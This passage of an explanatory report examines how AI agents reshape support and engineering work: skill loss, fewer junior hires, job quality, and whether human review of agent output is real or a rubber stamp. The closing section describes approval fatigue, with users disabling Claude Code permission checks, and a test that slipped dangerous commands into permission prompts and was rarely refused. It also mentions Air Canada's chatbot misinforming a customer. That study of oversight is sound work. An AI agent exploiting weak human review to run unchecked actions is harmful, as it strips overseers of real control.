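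All these doctors still performed the whole examination themselves. A representative whose agent runs the chat gets much less practice, so the colonoscopy findings may understate the risk. On the other hand, a representative can look up a forgotten refund rule, which isn't possible for an endoscopist who fails to notice a growth.

### What engineers report about themselves

Software engineers have described skill loss in more detail, but nobody tested their skills. Anthropic interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers for its 2025 study, and some worried that their skills were fading as they delegated more. One used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the answers instantly in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. Another said that engineers who debug by hand read a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the fault, and build up a picture of the whole system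 in the process. They miss out on this when Claude goes straight to the fault.

Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried about this more than about being unable to code alone. Some engineers occasionally did a task by hand to stay sharp.

Others were untroubled. One said their skills were certainly fading but could come back if needed. Another had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will go back to the way it was.

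People may misjudge changes in their own skills. Anthropic cites a study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped up their work on code they knew well. If developers can be wrong about their speed, which can be timed, they can also be wrong about whether they still understand a system. They could underestimate or overestimate what they have lost. For example, someone who notices they are slower to remember a command may conclude that they have lost more skill than they have.

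Mitchell and colleagues treat the loss as largely established and write that "oversight degrades the overseer", but their position paper has no new data. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. Surveys of office workers have linked frequent AI use to lower mental effort and weaker critical thinking. But Shen and Tamkin (2026) point out in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that such surveys may not show what causes what. For example, people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

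### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial to test whether people learn less when AI helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They asked 52 developers, most with at least four years' experience, to use Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Trio was new to the developers, so the trial measured how much they learned rather than whether they lost skills they already had.

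The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and writing code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half the developers had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

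The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and work out why, the skill a reviewer of agent output needs most. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

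Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores without AI to the errors those developers ran into and had to solve themselves. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI by how they had used it:

| How the developer used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
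| Kept asking it to find and fix faults | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as the developers without AI, or better. This suggests that the result depends on whether developers work to understand the answer, even if they did not write it. But there were only 26 people across the six groups, and they chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, and those who kept asking for repairs may already have been confused.

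The trial covered one session, with a quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which gave those with AI a reason to skip the learning. A new employee with a queue of customers is under similar pressure, but would meet the same problem again the next day and have another chance to learn it. The assistant in the trial only answered questions. An agent that does the whole task would leave the developer with even fewer errors to solve.

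### Routine cases as training

Beginners in many jobs start with easy cases, partly because an experienced colleague's time costs more and partly because beginners learn from them. A new representative who handles a few hundred ordinary refunds learns what an order record normally looks like, where the service fee appears and which explanations customers accept. When a refund is 55 short, they notice the odd line in the record. They could read about service fees in a rulebook, but practice teaches them to check for one. An Anthropic engineer described programmers learning the same way, by doing an easy instance of a task before struggling through a harder one, but Claude can remove the easy instance.

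At the invented support desk from the staffing calculations, 20 people shared 700 routine contacts a day before the agent was introduced. That was 35 each, so a recruit would have handled 700 after 20 working days. With the agent, 12 people share the 70 routine contacts it cannot resolve, or about six a day each, and a recruit needs 120 working days to handle 700. The company could restore the old pace for two trainees by sending them all 70, but they would still miss the plainest cases, which the agent resolves, and would have to learn what a normal contact looks like from slightly unusual ones.

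Workers can also lose the training they get from colleagues. One employee told Anthropic that they now took 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but said the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Juniors may well learn faster about what they ask, but a senior colleague can also notice what they have failed to ask, and learns from their questions which parts of the work people misunderstand.

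Lawyers have worried about this most openly. In *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Roberts and Wilkins argue that AI targets exactly the work that has trained junior lawyers, and that all competitors in the market are using up the supply of skill the profession depends on. A firm that pays to train juniors can later lose them to a rival, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

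Some law firms among Anthropic's customers have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together. The junior sees what the senior objects to and can ask why, which replaces part of what they would have learned by writing the draft and having it corrected. But juniors no longer have to write a first draft from scratch, and someone who has never done that may find it harder to notice what a draft leaves out. Reviewing together also takes up the senior lawyer's time, which AI drafting is supposed to save. It will take years to find out whether juniors trained this way become good reviewers.

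### The fall in junior hiring

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of new technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27 to 9 percent after early 2025, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Openings for juniors have dropped especially sharply since December 2025.

These are shares of a growing total. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that the company tripled in size and was hiring more technical staff than before. Since the junior share of hires fell by two-thirds, the number of juniors hired also fell unless technical hiring at least tripled. The number of juniors employed may well have risen, and it would have doubled if the technical staff tripled along with the company. Apart from AI, a company growing this fast has reason to prefer experienced people, because few of its staff have time to train anyone. Wilmers and colleagues link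 the change to the spread of agents, which happened over the same period, but one company's hiring record can't separate the effect of agents from that of rapid growth.

They also found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a task. This makes sense for a company whose agents carry out the tasks, but it also favours applicants who have already developed judgement elsewhere.

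Evidence from the wider labour market is weaker. TechInformed describes a working paper in which two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They did find tentative signs that those occupations were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25. HR Dive reports that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Slower hiring alone is also weak evidence about training, since it may reflect low demand for the work.

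A company can stop hiring beginners for some time before it notices any harm. Suppose it has 100 qualified reviewers, ten leave each year, and training takes three years. It needs ten recruits a year to replace them, so 30 people are in training at any time. If it stops recruiting, it saves on salaries immediately, and the people already in training keep the number of reviewers at 100 for three more years. In the fourth year, the number falls to 90. Even if the company starts recruiting again that day, the first new reviewers will qualify three years later, and by then the number will have fallen to 70.

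But the company may never need the missing 30. If agents improve enough in those years, 70 reviewers could be plenty, and the recruits would have spent three years learning a skill that was no longer in demand. An employer who stops training is betting that agents will improve that much. The bet looks better in programming, where agents have improved very quickly, than in work where a person must answer for the decision however capable the agent is.

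### Does the remaining job need more skill or less?

The job's demands can change as well as the worker's skill. The American writer and former coppersmith Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers change those demands. In his account, an employer buys a worker's time and must then get work out of it, but a craftsman who alone knows how to do a job also controls its pace. Managers therefore study the job, move the planning into an office and divide the rest into simple parts that lower-paid workers can do under instruction.

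One of Braverman's examples is machine tools that run from a program, and Armstrong and Shah compare today's support representatives to this case. Machinists could have learned to write the programs, but employers usually gave that work to office staff and left the machinists to load the parts and watch. In Braverman's view, the machine made this division possible, but employers chose it to save money and keep control.

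Braverman's account partly fits the Taobao desk. Alibaba had put the representatives' knowledge into decision trees, which the AI agent followed and the worker had no say in rewriting. But he predicts that the human will be left with simple work, and the worker who took over the refund had to make the diagnosis that the agent could not. His machinist is more like an employee who only approves payments against a checklist than one who resolves escalations.

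The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson partly take the opposing view in *Expertise* (2025). They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others, so automation can raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on which tasks it removes. A claims handler, for example, might type in claim forms and decide whether the policy covers the damage. If software takes over the typing, only people who can judge coverage can do the remaining work, so the job becomes more expert and fewer people qualify. Almost anyone can do the job if software judges the coverage and the handler keeps the typing.

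Autor and Thompson studied American occupations over about four decades. When automation removed an occupation's less expert tasks, as it did for accounting clerks, wages rose and employment fell. The reverse happened to inventory clerks, who lost their more expert tasks. Autor and Thompson estimated expertise from written descriptions of each occupation's tasks, and the period mostly predates language models. So the study is good evidence that both outcomes occur, but a support manager can't use it to predict which one to expect from an agent.

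Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on skill requirements at the companies in their MIT study. Some tools addressed the "bottleneck problem", in which simple tasks crowd out more valuable work. Removing those tasks leaves the expert part of the job, as in Autor and Thompson's favourable case. Other tools addressed the learning curve by helping novices perform as if they had more experience, which lowers the skill needed to start. In other cases, the people overseeing the AI needed at least as much expertise as before. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers and tool designers have considerable choice.

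This mixed result counts against the claims that AI always lowers or always raises the skill a job needs. It is what we would expect from Autor and Thompson's argument, and Braverman would at least have agreed that the employer decides. But interviews at about twenty companies in the early stages of adoption provide only rough evidence, and some effects on skill may have been too recent for managers to notice.

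A job can require more expertise while offering fewer ways to acquire it. At the invented support desk, most of the contacts left for people were hard, so the desk needed more expert staff just as it lost most of its practice cases. Autor and Thompson explain why such expertise becomes more valuable, but workers who want it for that reason still need a way to acquire it.

### Call centres and learning from suggestions

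The most encouraging evidence about novices comes from frontline work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled workers gained most. Shen and Tamkin list consulting, legal questions and writing as other work in which weaker performers benefited most. They also mention an exception among small business owners in Kenya, where AI advice improved results for strong performers but worsened them for weak ones.

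Higher output with AI doesn't prove that anyone learned, as the Norwegian trainees show. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without a technical background who could do technical tasks with AI but not after it was taken away. The call-centre researchers could check whether workers had learned because the assistant sometimes broke down. During those outages, workers still did better than before they first used it, particularly those who had followed its suggestions closely. The workers had apparently learned some of what it suggested.

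These workers still handled every conversation themselves. Dozens of times a day, they read a customer's message, saw a suggested reply, decided whether to use it and found out what happened next. If an agent finishes the easy chats alone, workers lose both the practice and the examples. The study therefore supports giving novices an assistant, but it provides much less evidence about making them supervisors of an agent.

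### What supervision itself teaches

Supervisors do learn things that the old job did not teach. Anthropic's engineers described learning to delegate tasks that are self-contained, easy to check or unimportant if they go wrong. They also took on work outside their specialty. One back-end engineer used Claude to build a complex user interface that they said they could not have built alone, and it impressed the designers.

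Such breadth makes review less reliable, because people are worst at reviewing work in the areas they know least. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experts rely too much on AI just outside their field, as when a skilled developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as clever in a dangerous way, like something a very talented junior might suggest. Seeing the danger took experience in security more than experience with Claude.

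The silent-defect experiment suggests the same, since experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in it. A reviewer who knows an agent's habits may know where to look, but still has to recognise a defect when they see one. Participants improved after feedback on their earlier solutions, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

Workers who resolve escalations get some feedback, because they talk to the customer and usually learn whether the remedy worked. They also keep practicing diagnosis. A person who only approves refunds or reads closed chats may never hear that a customer was underpaid. After a year and thousands of cases, they may be faster and more confident but still miss the same kinds of errors they missed at the start.

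## Are the new jobs better or worse for workers?

A job can use all of someone's skills and still wear them out, and a comfortable job may let skills fade, so job quality needs more than one test. Two tests from the 1970s are still standard, and reviewing an agent's output and handling its exceptions rate differently on them. Most recent surveys cover office workers, and the evidence on frontline workers comes mainly from call centres, where employers monitored staff closely long before AI agents.

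### Two tests of job quality

The American psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham set out the job characteristics model in 1976. It rates a job on five features: the variety of skills it uses, whether the worker completes a whole piece of work, how much the work matters to other people, autonomy, and feedback from the work itself. Hackman and Oldham combined ratings from 1 to 7 into a score for how motivating a job is likely to be:

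score = (variety + whole task + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback.

The model multiplies by autonomy and by feedback, so a job that almost entirely lacks either one scores badly however varied it is. The ratings below are invented to show how the model scores jobs on a support desk.

| | Representative before the agent | Reviewer of closed chats | Exception handler who chooses the remedy | Exception handler who follows a script |
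|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Whole task | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Significance | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Feedback | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 70 | 12 | 125 | 50 |

Reviewers see only the end of each case. Exception handlers join halfway through, but they get more feedback than reviewers because they deal with the customer. Whether their job is better than the old one depends on how much they are allowed to decide.

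Later research supports the five features more strongly than it supports the formula. Fried and Ferris reviewed nearly 200 studies in 1987 and found that adding up the ratings worked at least as well as the formula. When the ratings are added, the exception handler with a script ties with the old representative at 22 points, and the reviewer is still last with 13.

In 1979 Robert Karasek published the demand-control model, which classifies jobs by how hard and fast people have to work and how much say they have over how they do it. A job with high demands is "high-strain" if the worker has little control and "active" if the worker has plenty. Active jobs are tiring but let people learn. A job with low demands and little control is "passive". In 2012 Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on nearly 200,000 European workers and found that people in high-strain jobs had about a 23 percent higher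 risk of coronary heart disease, although other differences between the workers may explain some of that.

A reviewer who must review a fixed number of chats an hour against a checklist has a high-strain job. If the queue is short, the same job is passive. An exception handler nearly always faces high demands, so the strain depends on how much control they have, such as whether they can approve a refund or take ten minutes off after a bad call. At Taobao, workers could step into a chat whenever they chose, but the company assigned the chats and its procedures specified the remedies.

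Neither model covers pay. Karasek's original questions were also about workload, and they would miss much of the strain of being shouted at.

### Angry callers, interruptions and monitoring

In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada, said that workers now get more complex calls and angrier callers because AI takes the simple calls. He also said that many workers are on medication and that stress leave has risen, but the interview gives no figures.

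Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports on a Korean survey of 168 call-centre workers, conducted in autumn 2025 by a trade union federation's research institute. About 61 percent said conditions had worsened after AI arrived, and the average number of complaints they handled rose from 8.55 to 10.08 a day, or 18 percent. Only 1.5 percent said that management had consulted labour about introducing it. The sample is small, the sponsor has a side in the dispute, and because workers were surveyed only once, the earlier complaint figure has to come from memory. The institute also surveyed 706 people who had used AI at call centres, of whom 54 percent were dissatisfied and 18 percent satisfied.

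In the American study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, by contrast, customers were more polite to workers who had an AI assistant suggesting replies, and they asked for a manager less often. Those customers talked to a person from the start. When customers have to go through a machine first, they reach a worker after the machine has failed, as in Taobao's emotional escalations.

Supervising several agents brings a different strain, because any of them may need an answer at any time. In 2008, Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people answer emails with and without interruptions. Interrupted participants finished faster, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. The study used a short laboratory task, so it probably understates the effect of interruptions over a whole shift.

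Consultants at Boston Consulting Group found a similar pattern when they surveyed 1,488 American office workers at large companies (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, 2026). Of those who used AI, 14 percent had experienced mental fatigue from it (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Work that required close oversight of AI was associated with 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload (CHRO Association, *Patterns in AI Use*). Fatigue was most common in marketing, at 26 percent, and affected about 9 percent of managers (ITPro, *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*). The survey can't separate the effect of overseeing AI from that of having a demanding job that also involves it.

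Call-centre workers have complained about monitoring for decades, and research from the early 2000s linked it to stress. Language models make monitoring cheaper. O'Brady explained that managers used to raise one bad call, and the union could point to a year of good statistics. Now a manager who wants to dismiss someone, perhaps for complaining about conditions, can search transcripts of all their calls for mistakes. Even the best workers make some, and arbitrators often don't recognise that the company has singled a person out. Logs of every approval would expose a reviewer in the same way. Some union agreements restrict the use of performance data for discipline, and O'Brady's team studied cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor teams but not individuals.

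### Glean's survey of 6,000 workers

The largest survey on the work of checking AI is *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), from Glean, a company that sells AI software to employers. It covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. AI users spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI usable ("botsitting" in the survey), including 2.3 hours supplying background information, 2.2 hours checking output and 1.7 hours fixing mistakes. Only the checking closely resembles the job of reviewing an agent's work.

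Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that fixing mistakes was the most tiring part of working with AI. For every additional 10 percent of their AI time that workers spent fixing mistakes, they were 40 percent more likely to say AI had worn them out, compared with only about 10 percent for checking output. If this carries over to support desks, fixing an agent's mistakes may be more tiring than reading its successful work, even though the exception handler's job comes out better under the two classic models.

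Workers who spent at least 40 percent of their AI time on botsitting were 73 percent more likely than others to be looking for another job. The 73 percent probably refers to odds, since the survey reports odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, according to its methods section. If 25 percent of the other workers were looking, 73 percent higher odds would mean that about 37 percent of the frequent botsitters were looking, compared with 43 percent if the figure referred to probability.

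Workers' fear of losing their jobs might explain part of the link. At employers that had cited AI as a reason for layoffs, 62 percent of workers were looking for another job, compared with 19 percent at employers with no layoffs. Workers at the employers that had cited AI also spent more of their AI time on botsitting, 45 percent compared with 35 percent. Hinds and colleagues adjusted their main findings for factors including role, industry and how heavily people used AI, but they do not list layoffs as one of those factors.

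Glean's commercial interest is clearest in its survey's recommendation to give AI better access to a company's information. *AI Didn't Remove the Work, It Swapped Doing for Watching* (The Context, 2026) points out that this is close to what Glean sells. Glean also benefits if botsitting looks like a large problem. But not all the findings suggest that botsitting is waste. Workers who said AI had improved both their speed and their quality spent 40 percent of their AI time on it, compared with 33 percent for the least successful users.

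The survey left out frontline and manual workers, who Hinds and colleagues say deserve their own study, and a third of the sample worked in IT. But it included some customer-support staff. Only 39 percent of them trusted AI with important tasks, compared with 58 percent of all respondents, and they were less likely to say their employer had asked for feedback on its AI tools. In Karasek's terms, these workers have less control over a change that may be raising the demands on them.

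### Does AI take the tasks people enjoy?

About half of the workers in Glean's survey said AI had automated meaningful work they would have preferred to keep, but 57 percent wanted it to automate more of their job than they expected it to. These answers are consistent if AI is taking over tasks that workers want to keep instead of the ones they want to hand over.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how workers experience the tasks that AI is likely to affect. In the study, 202 American workers rated 171 computer tasks they knew well, on questions such as whether the task made them happy or helped them build relationships. A language model then simulated similar ratings for 10,131 tasks. The researchers used patents to estimate which tasks AI could plausibly do or speed up. Those tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while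 tasks that AI was less likely to affect scored higher on emotional awareness, relationships and in-person contact.

The differences were small. Ranjit and colleagues counted any statistically significant difference above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When they used only the human ratings, all seven differences except the one for creativity held up. The patents also show only what AI might do, and employers may still leave enjoyable tasks to people. The study therefore supports the modest claim that AI is not aimed only at drudgery, but it is weak evidence for the "mass demoralisation" that the researchers warn about, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026).

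The pattern could be good for frontline workers, since AI would do the paperwork and leave them more time with people. Anthropic's sales staff described roughly this. In Glean's survey, 26 percent of sales workers used time saved by AI to see more of customers or partners, compared with 19 percent of all respondents. The effect is the opposite when an AI agent talks to the customers itself. The Context reports Hinds's remark that employers increasingly expect customer-service staff who find meaning in relationships to supervise AI agents instead. Workers who handle exceptions still talk to customers, but they lose most of the pleasant conversations.

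### Translators and post-editing

Translators have corrected machine output for longer than almost anyone else in office work. The practice, called post-editing, was already being tested in the United States in the 1960s. In one test, described in a 1966 report by the National Academy of Sciences committee known as ALPAC, eight translators found post-editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. Post-editing tended to slow down fast translators and speed up slow ones.

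The gains grew as the software improved. Plitt and Masselot had 12 professional translators edit machine translations for the software company Autodesk in 2010. The translators processed 74 percent more words per hour on average, with individual gains ranging from 20 to 131 percent, and reviewers found fewer errors in the edited text than in ordinary translations.

How much of that gain reaches the translator depends on the rate. Agencies usually pay freelancers by the word, and pay less per word for post-editing because the machine has supplied a draft. Suppose the rate falls by 40 percent:

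new hourly pay = old hourly pay × 0.6 × new speed / old speed.

A translator who edits drafts has to work 67 percent faster to earn the same hourly pay as before. One who works only 20 percent faster earns 28 percent less per hour. Even a translator who works 74 percent faster earns just 4 percent more, so nearly all the gain goes to the agency or its client. Repairing a bad draft can take as long as translating from scratch.

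Data on translators' pay are patchy. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 members in January 2024. Of the translators who responded, 43 percent said generative AI had reduced the value of their income and 36 percent said it had cost them work, but members with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. According to American government statistics, the median pay of employed translators and interpreters rose 15 percent, from $51,830 in 2019 to $59,440 in 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 23 percent. These pay figures include interpreters, who do a different job, and exclude self-employed translators, who are the most exposed to per-word discounts. They are consistent with a modest loss of real income but can't show that machine translation caused it.

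Most frontline workers are paid by the hour, so faster work does not automatically cut their pay. An employer can still lower it by putting reviewers on a lower grade because they are "only checking". Paying by volume is riskier for workers, as it was for translators. Alibaba paid its workers per chat for the chats its agent was allowed to handle, so a chat that took a long time to repair earned the worker no more than one the agent finished alone.

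### Reverse centaurs and moral crumple zones

The writer Cory Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person whom a machine assists, and "reverse centaur" for a person who has to assist a machine. One of his examples of a reverse centaur is a delivery driver whose cameras and route software dictate every movement. In radiology, he contrasts two ways a hospital could use AI. It could give its radiologists a second opinion, which would make them more accurate but slower and more expensive. Or it could lay off most of them and keep a few to approve the AI's readings at high speed and take the blame for what it misses. Doctorow argues that investors need the second version, because only large savings on wages can justify the sums they have put into AI.

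This argument is about incentives, and so far radiology has not fit it. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Armstrong and Shah note that the number of radiologists has grown since then. Salesforce's smaller support desk fits the argument better, although nobody outside the company knows how fast the remaining staff have to work. Doctorow's distinction is most useful when applied to particular tasks. An Anthropic engineer who starts six agents and decides when to look at them is a centaur, even if the work is tiring. A reviewer who gets a new chat every minute and can't slow the queue or switch the agent off is a reverse centaur, in what Karasek would call a high-strain job.

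The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made a similar point to Doctorow's about blame in a 2019 paper, which introduced the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

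A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly supports this. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named this distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Uber was also at fault for cutting the crew from two people to one, which left one person in a job that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

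Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. No employee in the case had approved the answer. If the airline had assigned each chat to a worker, as Alibaba did, the tribunal would probably still have held the airline liable to the customer, but the airline would have had an employee to discipline.

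In Glean's survey, 40 percent of workers said they blamed AI when AI-generated work failed, and 29 percent said they blamed themselves. The survey doesn't show whom their managers blamed. Elish's cases show that operators are sometimes blamed, but she chose the cases for that reason, so they can't show how often it happens. Nobody appears to have counted how often employers punish reviewers for an agent's mistakes.

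### Workers who gain

The best evidence that these jobs can relieve drudgery comes from medicine. Doctors call the hours they spend on records at home "pajama time" and give them as one reason for leaving. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* followed doctors and other clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, as they tried AI tools that draft their notes. After 84 days, the proportion reporting burnout was about 21 percentage points lower. The study had no comparison group and most users did not answer the later survey, so the true effect may be smaller. Even so, many of these clinicians seem to have preferred reviewing drafts to typing notes themselves, and they continued to treat patients.

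The BCG survey also linked AI to either fatigue or relief, depending on what people used it for. It linked close oversight of AI to fatigue, but people who used AI to take over repetitive tasks reported 15 percent less burnout, according to daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents*.

Some workers like the new work for its own sake. Armstrong and Shah describe supervisory roles in which people interpret and troubleshoot what AI produces, which takes more skill and engages them more than reviewing text. They also cite surveys in which many workers preferred problem-solving to routine tasks, though some enjoyed the routine. A representative who has explained the same refund rule for five years may welcome harder problems more than a colleague who liked the easy chats.

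In Glean's survey, 68 percent of AI users were proud of the work they produced with it. The most successful users were 4.4 times as likely to be proud as the least successful. That comparison is partly circular, because the survey defined success by whether people said AI had improved their work. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* goes further and argues that agents give people more room to direct work and make decisions. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells agents. The claim is more convincing for employees who choose what to delegate than for those who receive a queue of output to check.

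### Reactor operators and machine minders

Supervising machines can be a very good job. Armstrong and Shah contrast operators in nuclear power and aerospace, whose work is intense but interesting and well paid, with factory workers who mind automated machines, earn less and are harder to recruit. In 2023, median pay in the United States was about $120,000 a year for nuclear reactor operators and under $50,000 for operators of computer-controlled machine tools, according to government figures.

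Reactor operators and machine minders both spend long periods watching, so monitoring alone can't explain the gap between their jobs. A reactor operator has to understand the whole plant, pass a licensing exam and keep training on a simulator, and can also shut the reactor down. A typical machine minder, like the machinists in Braverman's example, can do little more than stop the machine and call a technician. The reactor operator's job therefore has more variety and autonomy, and the licence limits how many people can compete for it.

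High stakes alone do not bring good pay. Uber's safety driver was also watching a machine that could kill, but needed no comparable licence. Pay depends more on how hard the worker is to replace. Exception handlers on a support desk may face harder cases than before, but much of what they know concerns one company's procedures and has little value elsewhere. If the employer can still recruit from the same pool of call-centre workers, they may take on the extra strain for the same pay.

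Some machinists, however, kept the interesting part of the job. Maryellen Kelley surveyed American plants with programmable machine tools in the 1980s and found that some had machinists write the programs, while others kept programming away from them. Managers of a support desk face the same choice when they decide who may correct the AI agent's instructions.

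## When does human review become a rubber stamp?

Human review becomes a rubber stamp when it has no real chance of changing the outcome. A reviewer who does have that chance can stop a wrong refund, even with no say over the agent's instructions. Rubber-stamping usually results from how the employer has set up the job. Even a conscientious claims handler will do it if the queue leaves no time to open the file.

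For review to be substantive, the reviewer needs enough time for each case, information that does not come only from the agent, the competence to use that information, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. If any one of these is missing, the others may achieve nothing. The examples below come mostly from health insurance, public services and lending, which are closer to frontline work than software is. Many of them, however, involve older and simpler systems than AI agents.

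### How each condition fails

Time is the easiest condition to check, because it takes only arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer must approve 1,200 cases in an eight-hour day:

28,800 seconds / 1,200 cases = 24 seconds per case.

If one reviewer at the hypothetical support desk has 400 working minutes to check 1,200 cases, each case gets 20 seconds. An average Taobao chat takes about 48 seconds to read, so the reviewer would have to decide before getting halfway through. Giving each case three minutes would take nine people.

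A reviewer who averages 24 seconds per case could still review a few carefully, for example by spending 10 seconds on each of 1,140 cases and almost five minutes on each of the other 60. That may be a sensible use of the day if there is a good way of choosing the 60, but the employer should then count only those 60 of the 1,200 cases as reviewed. Taking enough time doesn't prove much either, since many people in the silent-defect experiment took several minutes and checked the wrong thing.

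A reviewer's lack of information is harder to notice from outside. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account, as in the Taobao refund, can't tell whether the customer received the right amount. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening inside the loop.

The competence a reviewer needs depends on the work. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but Reid and colleagues point out that legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. An employer who saves money by putting reviewers on a lower grade may lose that competence.

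Reviewers may have the authority to override software but rarely use it. From 2014, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The likely reasons included lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the software was objective. The clerks may also have agreed with most of the profiles.

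The clearest example of a penalty is at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that one of its subsidiaries had told case managers to keep older patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of a lawsuit over the tool to proceed. If STAT's account is right, case managers could disagree with the algorithm about one patient but risked their jobs if they disagreed often.

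Most penalties for refusing are smaller. Approving may take one click, while refusing requires a written reason and puts the reviewer behind on the queue. Pay by volume, as at Taobao, also discourages refusing.

### Approval fatigue

A reviewer can have all five conditions and still stop using them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Unlike the displays in vigilance experiments, the software stops to request approval every time, and granting it becomes a habit.

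The best current figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

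Users were much more likely to refuse when Claude presented a plan for approval, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Someone can reject a sound plan because it isn't what they wanted, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it does show that the same kind of user will push back on some requests. A plan concerns the direction of the whole task, whereas permission requests can arrive by the dozen in the middle of it.

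Since most commands are harmless, 97 percent might be about right. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may come from a change in the mix of testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

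Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so adding a human approver would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

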